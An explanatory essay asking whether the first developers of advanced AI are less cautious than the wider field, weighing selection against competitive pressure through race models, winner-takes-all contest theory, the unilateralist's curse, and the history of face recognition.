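# Are the first developers of advanced AI less cautious than the rest of the field?

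## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

The claim is that the first developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are less cautious than the rest of their field because less cautious people are more likely to get there first. Building a very capable AI system requires a decision to begin, a great deal of money, willing staff, and speed. At each of these points, the argument goes, people who worry less about harm, or who mind it less, are more likely to continue, while more worried people hold back. If that is right, the leading group is less cautious than the field it came from, even though nobody in it has changed their views. The harms range from accidents and misuse to the loss of human control over AI systems, which some researchers think could end in human extinction.

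The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that safety work competes with capability work for the same resources, so developers who spend less on safety and take more risks may improve their systems faster. Rivals can then cut their own safety work to keep up. If they refuse, Carlsmith wrote, the most powerful systems might end up "in the hands of the least cautious and socially responsible actors". But he added that responsible developers may have an advantage of their own, better access to money and talent.

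The claim has a strong form, that the least cautious actor develops advanced AI first, and a weak form, that the first developers are less cautious than the field on average. A single careful first developer would refute the strong form, but most of the worry depends only on the weak form. If the weak form is true, that is already a reason not to let the front-runners alone judge what is safe.

### Who is at the frontier

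The frontier is the small group of developers whose AI models are the most capable at a given time. In December 2026, it consists of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models on coding, science and office work, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). These three developers' models are ahead of Meta's, Elon Musk's Grok models, and those of several Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba.

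The gap between the leading models and the rest is real but not huge. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of its index on 27 October, the leading model scored 58, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and the best models that anyone could already download scored 32. On cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best downloadable model six to seven months behind the leaders. The order also depends on the measure. In the user votes that the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the top three places, Meta came fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh, though those votes record which answers people like, not what a model can do.

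The lead also changes often, which is a problem for the strong claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index on 27 October. Google took the lead a day later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By mid-November Anthropic was back in front. It is implausible that the least cautious developer changed from Anthropic to Google and back in three weeks. "Arrives first" therefore has to mean something like being first to cross a definite threshold, rather than leading the index in a given month. The threshold could be building the first system that can do most paid work, or the first that can build its own successor without people.

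Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes two stages of training advanced AI models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, a model learns from a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. Developers test the result and decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards.

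Developing advanced AI takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter writer's scoreboard, lists commitments to buy computing power of $895 billion at Anthropic and $750 billion at OpenAI. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Progress also depends on know-how, so it matters who is willing to work at these companies. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and Anthropic credits better algorithms for much of the progress. AI now does part of the work too. By June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows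 for safety slowdown* (2026).

With only three companies in front and perhaps ten behind, a difference in caution between the two groups could easily be luck. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from medicine, business and the history of other technologies.

### Seeing a danger, accepting it, acting on it

Suppose two labs each finish a model, and each estimates a 10% chance that releasing it would end in catastrophe. One lab releases its model and the other withholds its own, even though they agree about the danger.

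Risk perception is how large an actor believes a risk is, and here it is the same for both labs. The labs differ in risk tolerance, which is how much risk of harm an actor accepts for a given gain and a given estimate of that risk. Caution is what an actor does to reduce risk, whether by testing, delaying, adding safeguards, or not proceeding at all. Outsiders can observe only caution, and only part of it.

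A crude rule shows the difference precisely. Let p be the lab's estimate of the chance of disaster, G its gain from releasing if all goes well, and H the harm, as the lab counts it, if things go badly. Releasing looks worthwhile to the lab when (1 − p) × G is larger than p × H, or equivalently when p is below G / (G + H). A lab that counts the harm as four times the gain will accept any risk under 20%, while one that counts it as nineteen times the gain will accept only risks under 5%. If both estimate the risk at 10%, only the first will release.

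A third lab has the strict 5% limit, but its staff sincerely believe that the risk is 1%, so it releases too. From the outside it behaves like the first lab, but better evidence of danger could stop it and might not stop the first. Carlsmith likewise distinguishes what decision-makers believe about a system from the harms and benefits they care about. The two can be difficult to separate, because beliefs depend partly on how thoroughly anyone has looked for danger. A lab that does little testing will find few reasons to worry and may believe it is acting responsibly.

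The rule doesn't specify whose harm H includes. A founder who puts their savings into a restaurant loses their own money if they misjudge the odds, whereas a developer of a dangerous AI system keeps much of the profit if things go well and shares the damage with everybody else if they don't. If the first lab's H of four times the gain covers only its own losses, and outsiders would bear another 95 times the gain, then counting everyone's losses lowers the acceptable risk from 20% to 1%. A lab can therefore have ordinary caution about its own losses and still impose a risk that the people exposed to it would never accept. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and Carlsmith compares it to carbon emissions. The comparison is imperfect, as Carlsmith notes, because in the worst cases the developers and their families would soon be among the victims.

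This limits what studies of entrepreneurs can show. Someone who bets their own house may not be equally willing to bet a stranger's.

### Selection or pressure

If frontier developers are less cautious, either a selection effect or a pressure effect could explain the difference. A selection effect is a difference between a group and the wider population that arises from how members enter, stay in or leave the group. A pressure effect is a change in an actor's conduct caused by its competitive position, whatever its character.

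Competitive pressure can raise a lab's limit without changing its beliefs or conscience. Suppose a rival of the lab that stopped at 5% is about to release something similar, so that holding back now means losing customers and perhaps the company. If releasing is now worth three times as much to the lab, its limit rises from 5% to about 14%, and it releases the model it shelved at 10%. Formal models produce more extreme results. In the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms in a large enough market race even when winning has a negative expected value for them.

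If selection is the problem, it helps to change who gets the money, the licence or the job. If pressure is the problem, a more careful replacement would soon behave like the person they replaced, so it helps more to set a limit that binds all the competitors at once. Some people at the frontier describe their own situation as one of pressure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. He has since proposed common limits that the labs could adopt. A worried developer under pressure would write this, but the offer commits him to little until someone accepts it.

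Two kinds of comparison could settle the matter, though statements won't. One is to measure how cautious people or organisations are before they enter the race, and see whether those who enter already differed from those who stay out. Competitive position can't explain a difference at that point, because nobody holds one yet. The other is to follow one developer as its position changes. If it becomes less cautious when it falls behind and more cautious again when it catches up, its character is a poor explanation for its lack of caution.

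Google would be a natural case for the second method. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google went more than seven months without a new model above its lighter "Flash" class, then returned to the top three on 30 September 2026. A researcher could ask whether Google's testing got shorter while it was behind. They would need to compare Google with labs whose position did not change over the same months, since models everywhere were becoming more capable and rules were changing. They would also need to track staff changes, because if worried employees quit while a company is losing, the company becomes less cautious through selection again.

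A laboratory game avoids most of these problems. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired off 338 people and had them choose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development each round. Safe moved a player one step forward. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but increased their chance of a setback if they won or tied. That chance was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The players also took a standard test of their willingness to take risks.

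That appetite did not predict who played Unsafe. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen it, and players who were behind chose it more than players who were ahead. This looks like a response to pressure, although the finding on position is fragile. The researchers tested for it after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the estimate is barely significant at the usual threshold in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

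The same data also offer some support for the other side. Winners had played Unsafe more often than losers, as expected given that Unsafe is faster, so the people who finished first were on average less careful. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it, which seems to reflect a lasting disposition other than the one the risk test measures. The game is limited as evidence because its players didn't decide whether to race, which is where much of the selection is supposed to happen, and because the setback hit only the player whose choices caused it.

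### Less cautious than whom?

The field average is the typical caution of a comparison group, which has to be stated because choosing a different group can reverse the answer.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People at the frontier often give higher estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for things going "really, really badly"; up to 20% from Elon Musk; and over 10% from Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, for extinction within a decade. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*,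 cites a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

So these people are a poor fit for the simplest version of the claim, that developers can't see the danger. If they are less cautious than the typical researcher, it is more likely because they tolerate more risk or are under pressure than because they see less danger. But these are only the people who chose to speak up, and they weren't all answering the same question. "Really, really badly" covers more than extinction does. The comparison also depends on which average is used, since Hubinger's figure is double the researchers' median but could be below their mean. It depends, too, on who counts as a researcher. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, so excluding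 them raises the average.

Comparing the first developers with their rivals is a natural way to study caution itself, and outside ratings of companies' safety practices are relevant evidence. This comparison can miss a lack of caution that both groups share. If careful people tend not to start AI companies, the leaders and their rivals might look equally cautious, yet both be much bolder than the people who considered starting one and decided against it.

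Those people are the ideal comparison for the selection claim, but there is no list of them. The nearest visible substitute is people who leave, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". However, leavers are an odd sample because they chose to join in the first place.

The remaining option is to let the public set the standard, since they bear most of the risk and so have the strongest claim to do so. Good data on their views are scarce. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a poll of readers of the science site *Live Science* in which 46% of respondents wanted AI development halted because of existential risk, but respondents to such polls are self-selected. Self-selection can have a large effect: the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average estimate of 50.5% before anyone had spoken, about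 three times the researchers' mean. Axios makes the more telling point that almost nobody would accept a 10% chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. By that standard, the whole AI industry is incautious, not just its leaders.

### Where selection can act

Selection can enter at six stages, and it can favor caution at some and boldness at others. The first is the decision to start. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides, so the step is taken more often than it should be. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The second is funding, where investors may prefer bold founders or people who seem safe to trust with a billion dollars. The third is staffing, which depends on who applies, who quits and whom the company dismisses. Some of the labs that get this far then pull ahead of the others, and skipping precautions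 may help them do so.

The last two stages are the first test of the finished system and its deployment. The closest parallel to the first test that has a long record is a first-in-human trial, the first test of a drug or treatment in people. At deployment, customers have to adopt the system while its faults are still unknown. Many AI companies have a safety framework for this stage, a set of published rules on which tests and safeguards they apply as their models become more capable. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

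## Why the fastest competitor tends to be less cautious than average

Suppose ten developers have decided to build advanced AI and have the money and people to do it, and that caution slows them down a little because tests take months and an unreleased model earns nothing. The fastest of the ten will then tend to be less cautious than their average, even if none of them becomes less cautious in response to its rivals. It probably won't be the least cautious, since speed also depends on talent, money and luck.

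### The leader's expected caution

How much less cautious than average the fastest developer tends to be depends on how strongly caution and speed are linked and how many developers compete. We measure each developer's speed and caution in standard deviations from the field average, so 0 is average and about two-thirds of developers fall between −1 and +1 on each trait. We assume that the two traits jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with correlation r. At r = −1, a faster developer is always less cautious, and at r = 0, speed doesn't help predict caution.

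Under these assumptions, a developer's caution is the sum of two parts:

caution = r × speed + remainder

The remainder is the part of a developer's caution that is unrelated to its speed, and it averages zero. Selecting the fastest developer doesn't favor a high or low remainder, so the leader's remainder also averages zero. The leader's expected caution is therefore r times its expected speed.

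That expected speed is the expected maximum of n random draws from the bell curve, where n is the number of developers. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, puts the average distance between the highest and lowest of ten draws at 3.078. The curve is symmetric, so the highest draw lies on average half that distance above the mean, or 1.54. With r = −0.3, this gives:

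leader's expected caution = −0.3 × 1.54 = −0.46 standard deviations

A correlation of −0.3 is weak. Speed would account for only 9% of the variation in caution, and someone watching these ten developers might not notice a pattern. Yet the leader would be less cautious than average about 68% of the time. The table gives the leader's expected caution for other values and, in brackets, the chance that the leader is below average.

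| Correlation r | 3 developers | 10 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.08 (53%) | −0.15 (56%) | −0.25 (60%) |
| −0.3 | −0.25 (60%) | −0.46 (68%) | −0.75 (78%) |
| −0.6 | −0.51 (71%) | −0.92 (85%) | −1.50 (96%) |

The leader's shortfall depends less on the number of developers than on the correlation, r. Going from ten developers to a hundred makes the shortfall about 1.6 times as large, while doubling r doubles it. Nobody has a good estimate of r for AI developers, so the table shows how large the shortfall would be for a given r but can't show that the correlation exists.

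The shortfall in caution is smaller for the three fastest companies than for a single leader. The three fastest of ten have an average speed of 1.07, so at r = −0.3 their average caution is −0.32.

The leader is usually not the least cautious developer. At r = −0.3, the least cautious of ten developers comes first about one time in five, and the most cautious about one time in twenty-five. On average, about three of the leader's nine rivals are less cautious than the leader. *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant* (David, O'Connell and Yang, 1977) works out where the top scorer on one trait is likely to rank on another.

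The fastest AI developer can easily be less cautious than average without being the least cautious of all. The pseudonymous blogger Thrasymachus explains why in *Why the tails come apart*. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record aren't the best players of their time, even though a fast serve helps. Very few people have an extreme serve, and they are likely to be unremarkable at everything else. Many more have an excellent serve, and a few of those are excellent at other things too. Similarly, only one company is the most reckless AI developer, and it would also need talent and money to win. A commenter on the essay adds that the chance of one competitor being the most extreme in both respects shrinks as the field grows. So a larger field makes the leader less cautious on average, but also less likely to be the least cautious developer.

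### An erratic team has an edge

So far each developer has had a fixed speed. In practice results vary, and they vary more for some teams than for others. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organisation theorist James March modelled a contest in which only first place counts. He found that a competitor can improve its chances of winning by becoming less predictable, even if it doesn't get better on average.

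If ten teams have the same average performance and the same standard deviation, each wins 10% of the time. If one team's standard deviation is twice that of the others, it wins 24% of the time and each of the others wins about 8.5%. The erratic team also comes last 24% of the time, but when only first place counts, coming last is no worse than coming second.

The erratic team can be worse than its rivals on average and still win more often than any of them. If its average is half of a rival's standard deviation below theirs, it wins 17% of the time. At one full standard deviation below, it wins 12%, whereas a steady team that far behind would win 1.5%. The advantage disappears at about 1.2 standard deviations below, where the erratic team wins as often as each rival even though its typical result is worse than 88% of theirs.

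The size of this effect depends on the number of competitors. Against 99 steady rivals, the erratic team wins 11% of the time instead of 1%, and it can carry a handicap of more than two standard deviations. Against two rivals, it wins 40% of the time instead of 33%. Against a single rival of the same average quality, it gains nothing. March describes the opposite limit, in which the number of rivals grows indefinitely and average performance stops mattering. Few companies are competing in AI, so the effect there is modest.

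How likely the winner is to be erratic depends on how many of the teams are erratic. In the ten-team example, a steady team still wins 76% of the time because there are nine of them. If five of the ten teams were erratic, one of those five would win 78% of the time.

This result is about variance in speed, so it bears on caution only if the choices that widen the spread also raise the danger. A lab could risk all its investors' money on a strange new design and still test the finished system thoroughly. But the link is plausible for some choices. March observes that knowledge tends to make performance more reliable, which can cut off the best outcomes along with the worst ones. A lab that checks each step before building on it should have fewer failures, and perhaps also fewer sudden leaps. Skipping those checks might speed a lab up by a year or set it back by a year.

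The teams in this example also don't choose their spread. When competitors can choose it, a winner-takes-all prize gives them a reason to gamble. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) shows that, in a mathematical model, such a prize maximizes the top-ranked player's expected result, even where gambling lowers everyone's average. A sponsor who cares only about the best entry will therefore prefer it. But this is a pressure effect, and it would occur even if all the players were identical and naturally timid.

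### What happens over many rounds

In *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) modeled contests in which winners multiply and losers disappear, and found that risk-takers only sometimes take over the whole field. Economists had long supposed that risk-takers would take over in patent races and similar contests, because a small advantage in each round might eventually add up.

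In the model, each player inherits a fixed preference for one lottery out of a small set. Players meet at random in groups of a given size, and each draws a result from its preferred lottery. The player with the highest result leaves as many offspring as the group had members, all with the winner's preference, and the losers leave none. Players never learn or change strategy, so only selection changes how common each preference is.

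One of their examples compares a safe lottery that always pays 1 with a risky one that pays 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, which also averages 1. In groups of two, a safe player who meets a risky one wins two times in three, so the safe players take over. The risky lottery's larger top payoff doesn't help, because winning by a lot counts no more than winning by a little.

In groups of ten, the same two lotteries give the opposite result, and the risky players take over. A single risky player among nine safe ones wins a third of the time, far more than the fair share of a tenth. A single safe player among nine risky ones wins only if all nine are unlucky, which happens less than 3% of the time.

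Dekel and Scotchmer proved a general version of this. In large enough groups, selection favors the lottery with the better chance of very high results, a property they call tail dominance. The chances of lower results stop mattering because the winner's result in a large group is almost always very high.

The result weakens again if the whole population competes in one contest instead of many separate groups. Consider two lotteries with equally likely outcomes, where the first pays 1 or 2 and the second pays 0 or 2. The first is better because its worst outcome is higher, and in the model with many groups it takes over. In one enormous contest, however, somebody always draws a 2, and chance decides among those who did. The first lottery's advantage no longer matters, because the two differ only in their bad outcomes, which never decide the contest. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that, in a large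 population competing in a single contest, a lottery does win out if it offers some chance of a result that the other can never match.

AI development looks more like one contest than like many, so the case for risk-takers taking over is clearest if boldness lets them achieve something that careful developers can't. If it only gets the same system built a few months earlier, whether it decides the contest depends on how close the race is. In the model, risk-takers also need many generations to take over, with newcomers copying the winners of each. A race to the first system that can build its own successor might happen only once, in which case the single-contest odds would apply.

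Another model, in the philosopher Cailin O'Connor's *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), centres on copying. It simulates 100 competing university labs, each equally likely to start out conservative or risk-taking. A conservative lab succeeds at 80% of its projects and earns one unit of credit per success. A risk-taking lab earns between 2 and 20 units per success, depending on the version of the simulation, but succeeds less often, and a quarter to a half of the risk-takers never succeed at all. In every round, an old lab closes. The lab with the most credit in a random sample then founds a new one that takes the same approach, as successful professors' students do when they start their own labs.

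Risk-taking labs did far better than their average payoff suggests. When they earned 0.5 units per round on average, against 0.8 for conservative labs, each type took over about equally often. When the two averages were nearly equal, the risk-takers took over every time. This happened for the reason March gave. The few labs at the very top founded most of the new ones, and those few were mostly risk-takers that did well. Fiercer competition strengthened the effect, because a good record was not enough when a new lab's founder had to come top of a larger sample.

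But risk-takers did worse when their success was hard to pass on. O'Connor argues that a student who catalogues newts can do it about as well as their teacher did, while Einstein's students couldn't repeat what Einstein did. Conservative labs tended to dominate in runs where each new risk-taking lab drew a new chance of success. In runs where new labs inherited their parent's success rate, risk-taking spread, but the risk-taking labs that spread were the ones with high success rates, so risk-taking also became less risky.

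If an AI company leads because a risky bet succeeded, a rival that copies its boldness will usually fail. If it leads because its staff know how to do something, people who leave can take with them both that knowledge and the company's habits, including bad ones. O'Connor uses the simulations to show how such a process could work and doesn't claim that real science follows it. The simulations also cover only the risk that a project fails, which is very different from the risk that it hurts people.

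### Extreme success as a warning sign

By the same reasoning, a competitor's success is evidence of its likely character. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) interprets March's model to mean that when competition is intense, winning may be a sign of high variance and excessive risk-taking rather than of merit.

In 2012 Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu went further, with a model in which the most successful competitors can be worse than the runners-up. Each competitor's result depends on its merit and on how strongly early success feeds later success, as when a song gets more airplay because it is popular. If this feedback varies more between competitors than merit does, the top results come mostly from early luck amplified by strong feedback. Competitors just below the top depended less on luck, so their expected merit is higher.

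Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts in the American pop charts between 1980 and 2008. After a top-20 hit, an act's next single reached only between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that had reached places 22 to 30 did best on average with their next single.

This result is about luck, and a lucky competitor isn't necessarily an incautious one. But the two are connected, because some practices expose a competitor to more luck, both good and bad. Summarizing a series of papers on the subject, Denrell writes that high and sustained performance can indicate risky and inefficient practices. Repeated rounds of competition don't necessarily correct for this. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found that the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

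This is a reason not to treat an AI company's lead as proof that its methods are sound. Ten years without a disaster could come from good precautions or from good luck despite poor ones, and it is hard to tell which by looking only at the company that came first.

### When the fastest is the more cautious

All of the arithmetic about the leader's caution depends on r being negative, meaning that faster developers tend to be less cautious. This doesn't follow from the assumption that precautions slow a developer down, which is part of the best-known model of an AI race, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

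The reason is that developers differ in resources, which here means skill, money and computing power together. Resources make a developer faster. They may also make it more cautious, since a rich lab can afford a large testing team and has more to lose from a scandal. Suppose that

speed = a × resources − b × caution + luck

where a is the benefit of resources and b is the cost of caution. Let k be the correlation between resources and caution. If every quantity except luck has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between caution and speed is

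r = a × k − b

In these examples, a is 0.8 and b is 0.3. If well-resourced developers are no more cautious than others, k is 0 and r is −0.3, as in the example at the start. If k is 0.375, the two effects cancel and the leader's expected caution is average. If k is 0.75, r is +0.3, the expected caution of the fastest of ten developers is 0.46 standard deviations above average, and the leader is more cautious than average about two-thirds of the time. Caution slows a developer by the same amount in all three cases, so any of these developers could still go faster by being less cautious.

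The sign can also flip because b is negative, meaning that some precautions save time. An engineer who finds a fault early doesn't have to rebuild everything that rests on it. Precautions against a system failing are probably more likely to save time than precautions against a system working too well. Tests that make a model more reliable also make it easier to sell, while a six-month delay to study whether it could help someone build a weapon brings the developer little benefit.

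Studies of other competitive fields suggest that more able competitors are often more cautious. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) reviews several of these studies. Less able chicken farmers chose methods with more variable results, and managers whose mutual funds trailed the industry average at mid-year made their portfolios riskier. The pattern has exceptions. In one study, the leading fund managers took more risk and the trailing ones took less. *Competitive dynamics in forecasting* (2012) reports the more common pattern among stock analysts. When markets became volatile, low-skilled analysts moved further from the consensus forecast than high-skilled ones.

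This evidence counts against assuming a negative r, but I would be wrong to call it strong.

The analysts and fund managers mostly risked their own reputations and their clients' returns, and their gambles did not endanger strangers. Some of them also took risks because they were behind, which is a pressure effect. If weak competitors gamble while strong ones avoid risk, March's result still applies to the gamblers, and one of them will occasionally overtake everyone.

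Competition doesn't always make people check their work less. In an experiment by Brookins and colleagues, people guessed whether most of 15 face-down cards were red or green, and could turn cards over before guessing. More checking made each guess more accurate but left less time for further guesses. When people knew nothing about their rivals, those paid by rank checked more than those paid for their own score. They checked less only when they could see both how much their rivals checked and how well those rivals scored.

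Two traits can also be positively correlated across the whole field but negatively correlated among those at the top. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* gives school test scores as an example. Across all pupils, those who are better at mathematics tend to be better at verbal tests too. Within any one school the relation can be reversed, because schools tend to admit pupils with similar total scores, so a pupil admitted with weaker mathematics must have had stronger verbal skills.

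AI developers could follow the same pattern. In the example where r is +0.3 across the field, the correlation among developers with equal resources is about −0.24, because differences in resources no longer hide how much caution slows developers down. The best-resourced labs would then be more cautious than the field as a whole. The fastest of them would tend to be less cautious than its closest rivals, though it could still be more cautious than the average AI developer.

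## How the most optimistic judge of a risk comes to act first

Someone has to begin before developers can race, and that first step is subject to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calculates how often this goes wrong. The actors in its model all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about whether a particular step would achieve it.

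### The arithmetic of acting alone

Suppose several labs could each release a powerful system, and that releasing it would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. The labs don't know this value. Each estimates it with its own error and releases the system if the estimate is above zero. The errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each lab is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it.

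A lab goes ahead only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time, so a single lab gets the decision right 84% of the time. But five labs avoid the harm only if all five hold back, which has a probability of 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%. At least one lab therefore goes ahead 58% of the time when there are five labs, and 82% of the time when there are ten.

Nobody in this example is reckless, selfish or biased. The labs' average estimate is close to the truth, but the lab with the highest estimate acts first, and with ten labs that estimate is usually far too high. Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner often pays too much because they overestimated the prize the most.

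The opposite error, in which all five labs hold back from a good step, almost never happens. If the true value is +1, it occurs in about one in 10,000 cases. A group like this will therefore take nearly every good step available to it, but also many bad ones.

The model leaves out differences in risk tolerance. Suppose some labs would go ahead at an estimate of −1 while others require +1, and these thresholds vary around zero as much as the errors do. Then at least one of five labs goes ahead 75% of the time. The lab most eager to release will usually be both too optimistic and unusually tolerant of risk.

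The model also assumes that the labs' errors are independent, which is doubtful for AI companies that read the same papers and hire from the same universities. Shared errors weaken the curse, because ten labs with the same opinion are no more likely to take the harmful step than one lab. The table shows how often at least one lab takes that step.

| Labs able to act | Basic model | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Risk tolerance also varies |
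|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 24% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 75% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 94% |

### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, someone who could act alone for the common good should become just enough less willing to do so that the group acts neither too often nor too rarely. They suggest three ways to do this.

The obvious remedy is for the labs to pool their evidence, which should make their estimates converge on something more accurate. This fails when the evidence is dangerous to share, or when the labs don't know who the others are. People also keep disagreeing after seeing the same facts.

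An actor who can't talk to the others can still discount its own estimate, as a sensible bidder does at an auction, by asking what the step is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and declined. In the paper's example, where good and bad steps are equally common, an actor should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four. If all four actors use that threshold, a step worth −1 goes ahead about 9% of the time instead of 50%, while a step worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. But each actor needs to know roughly how many others there are and how they reason, and according to the paper, real people will rarely manage the calculation.

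The third way is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, or in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor can follow existing laws and customs, call a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. If our five labs vote and accept the majority's decision, the harmful release goes ahead only 3% of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA that combines genes from different organisms) until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 could agree on safety guidelines.

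Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't take a step only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. Leaving them out of a vote on whether to take it biases the result in favour of going ahead. A vote among the frontier AI companies would have this bias, since it would exclude everyone who thought frontier AI too dangerous to build.

The curse can also stop good things from happening if any one actor can block them. One of the paper's examples is a treaty that every signatory has to ratify. If a pause in AI development would collapse as soon as one lab refused to join, the lab with the lowest opinion of the pause decides whether it happens.

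### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks society already copes with many of the situations it describes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the problem. Most entrepreneurs are too optimistic about their own ideas, but the economy benefits from their trying. The risk of acting depends on whether a later step will catch a mistake.

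Armstrong names three situations where it might not: very rare but extreme disasters, badly regulated areas, and new technologies. His example of bad regulation is leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments weren't equipped to control pollution. He wrote that future AI would fit all three, so his response strengthens the case for worrying about the curse with AI. Governments have started to regulate AI since 2016, and the curse matters less if they do it well.

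The historical record is a bigger problem. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved history, because mavericks started much of what now counts as progress while most of their contemporaries opposed them. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Their working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), was more frank, calling it "embarrassing" that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, an example the published version omits.

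They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the rest, such as Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Or past societies may have been so conformist that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. In that case the principle would have done harm then but could help now, if scientists have become less deferential. The working paper also suggests that humanity may have taken one long gamble on science and been lucky so far, which doesn't prove that the gamble was wise.

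The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people still face pressure to conform, since dissenters lose funding, promotions and friends, and in some countries their freedom. Its heroes include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands. The essay concludes that people who want to stop something should argue about its specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule against acting alone.

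This is good advice, but the examples are a poor guide to AI. Tubman and Schindler mostly risked their own lives, and a hospital that tried handwashing could have stopped if it didn't work. A lab that releases a dangerous system mostly risks other people's lives and may not be able to take it back. We also can't learn from history how humanity fares with steps that might end in extinction, because nobody would be left to record the failure. One commenter on the essay suggests "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," which is a reasonable compromise.

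### Google, Facebook and Clearview AI

Face recognition is one technology that large companies built but held back until a small one went ahead. In May 2011 Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a conference that Google had "built that technology and withheld it" because of what could follow from its use, according to RCR Wireless (2011). Earlier that month he had predicted that "some company" would "cross that line", as MediaPost reported.

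Google also had reasons besides ethics for holding back its face-recognition system. Schmidt feared that popularising the technology would provoke sweeping laws, as IAPP reported in *Schmidt* (2011). The system was also not very accurate, which would have made it easier to give up. Schmidt later told an audience in Minnesota that it had a 50% chance of identifying someone from a front-on shot if at least 13 pictures of them were online, according to the Star Tribune. Within weeks of Schmidt's remarks, Google bought a face-recognition company, and the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, in *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, advised judging Google by its actions.

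Facebook had a prototype too. In Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill described a video she had watched in which Facebook engineers fixed a smartphone to a baseball cap, and the phone called out the name of whoever the wearer looked at. Facebook didn't release the device. SiliconANGLE's *The rise and fall of Clearview.AI and the evolution of facial recognition* (2023) draws on Hill's book to give a less flattering account, in which Facebook was in a position to wait for another company to break through and switched its code off without deleting it.

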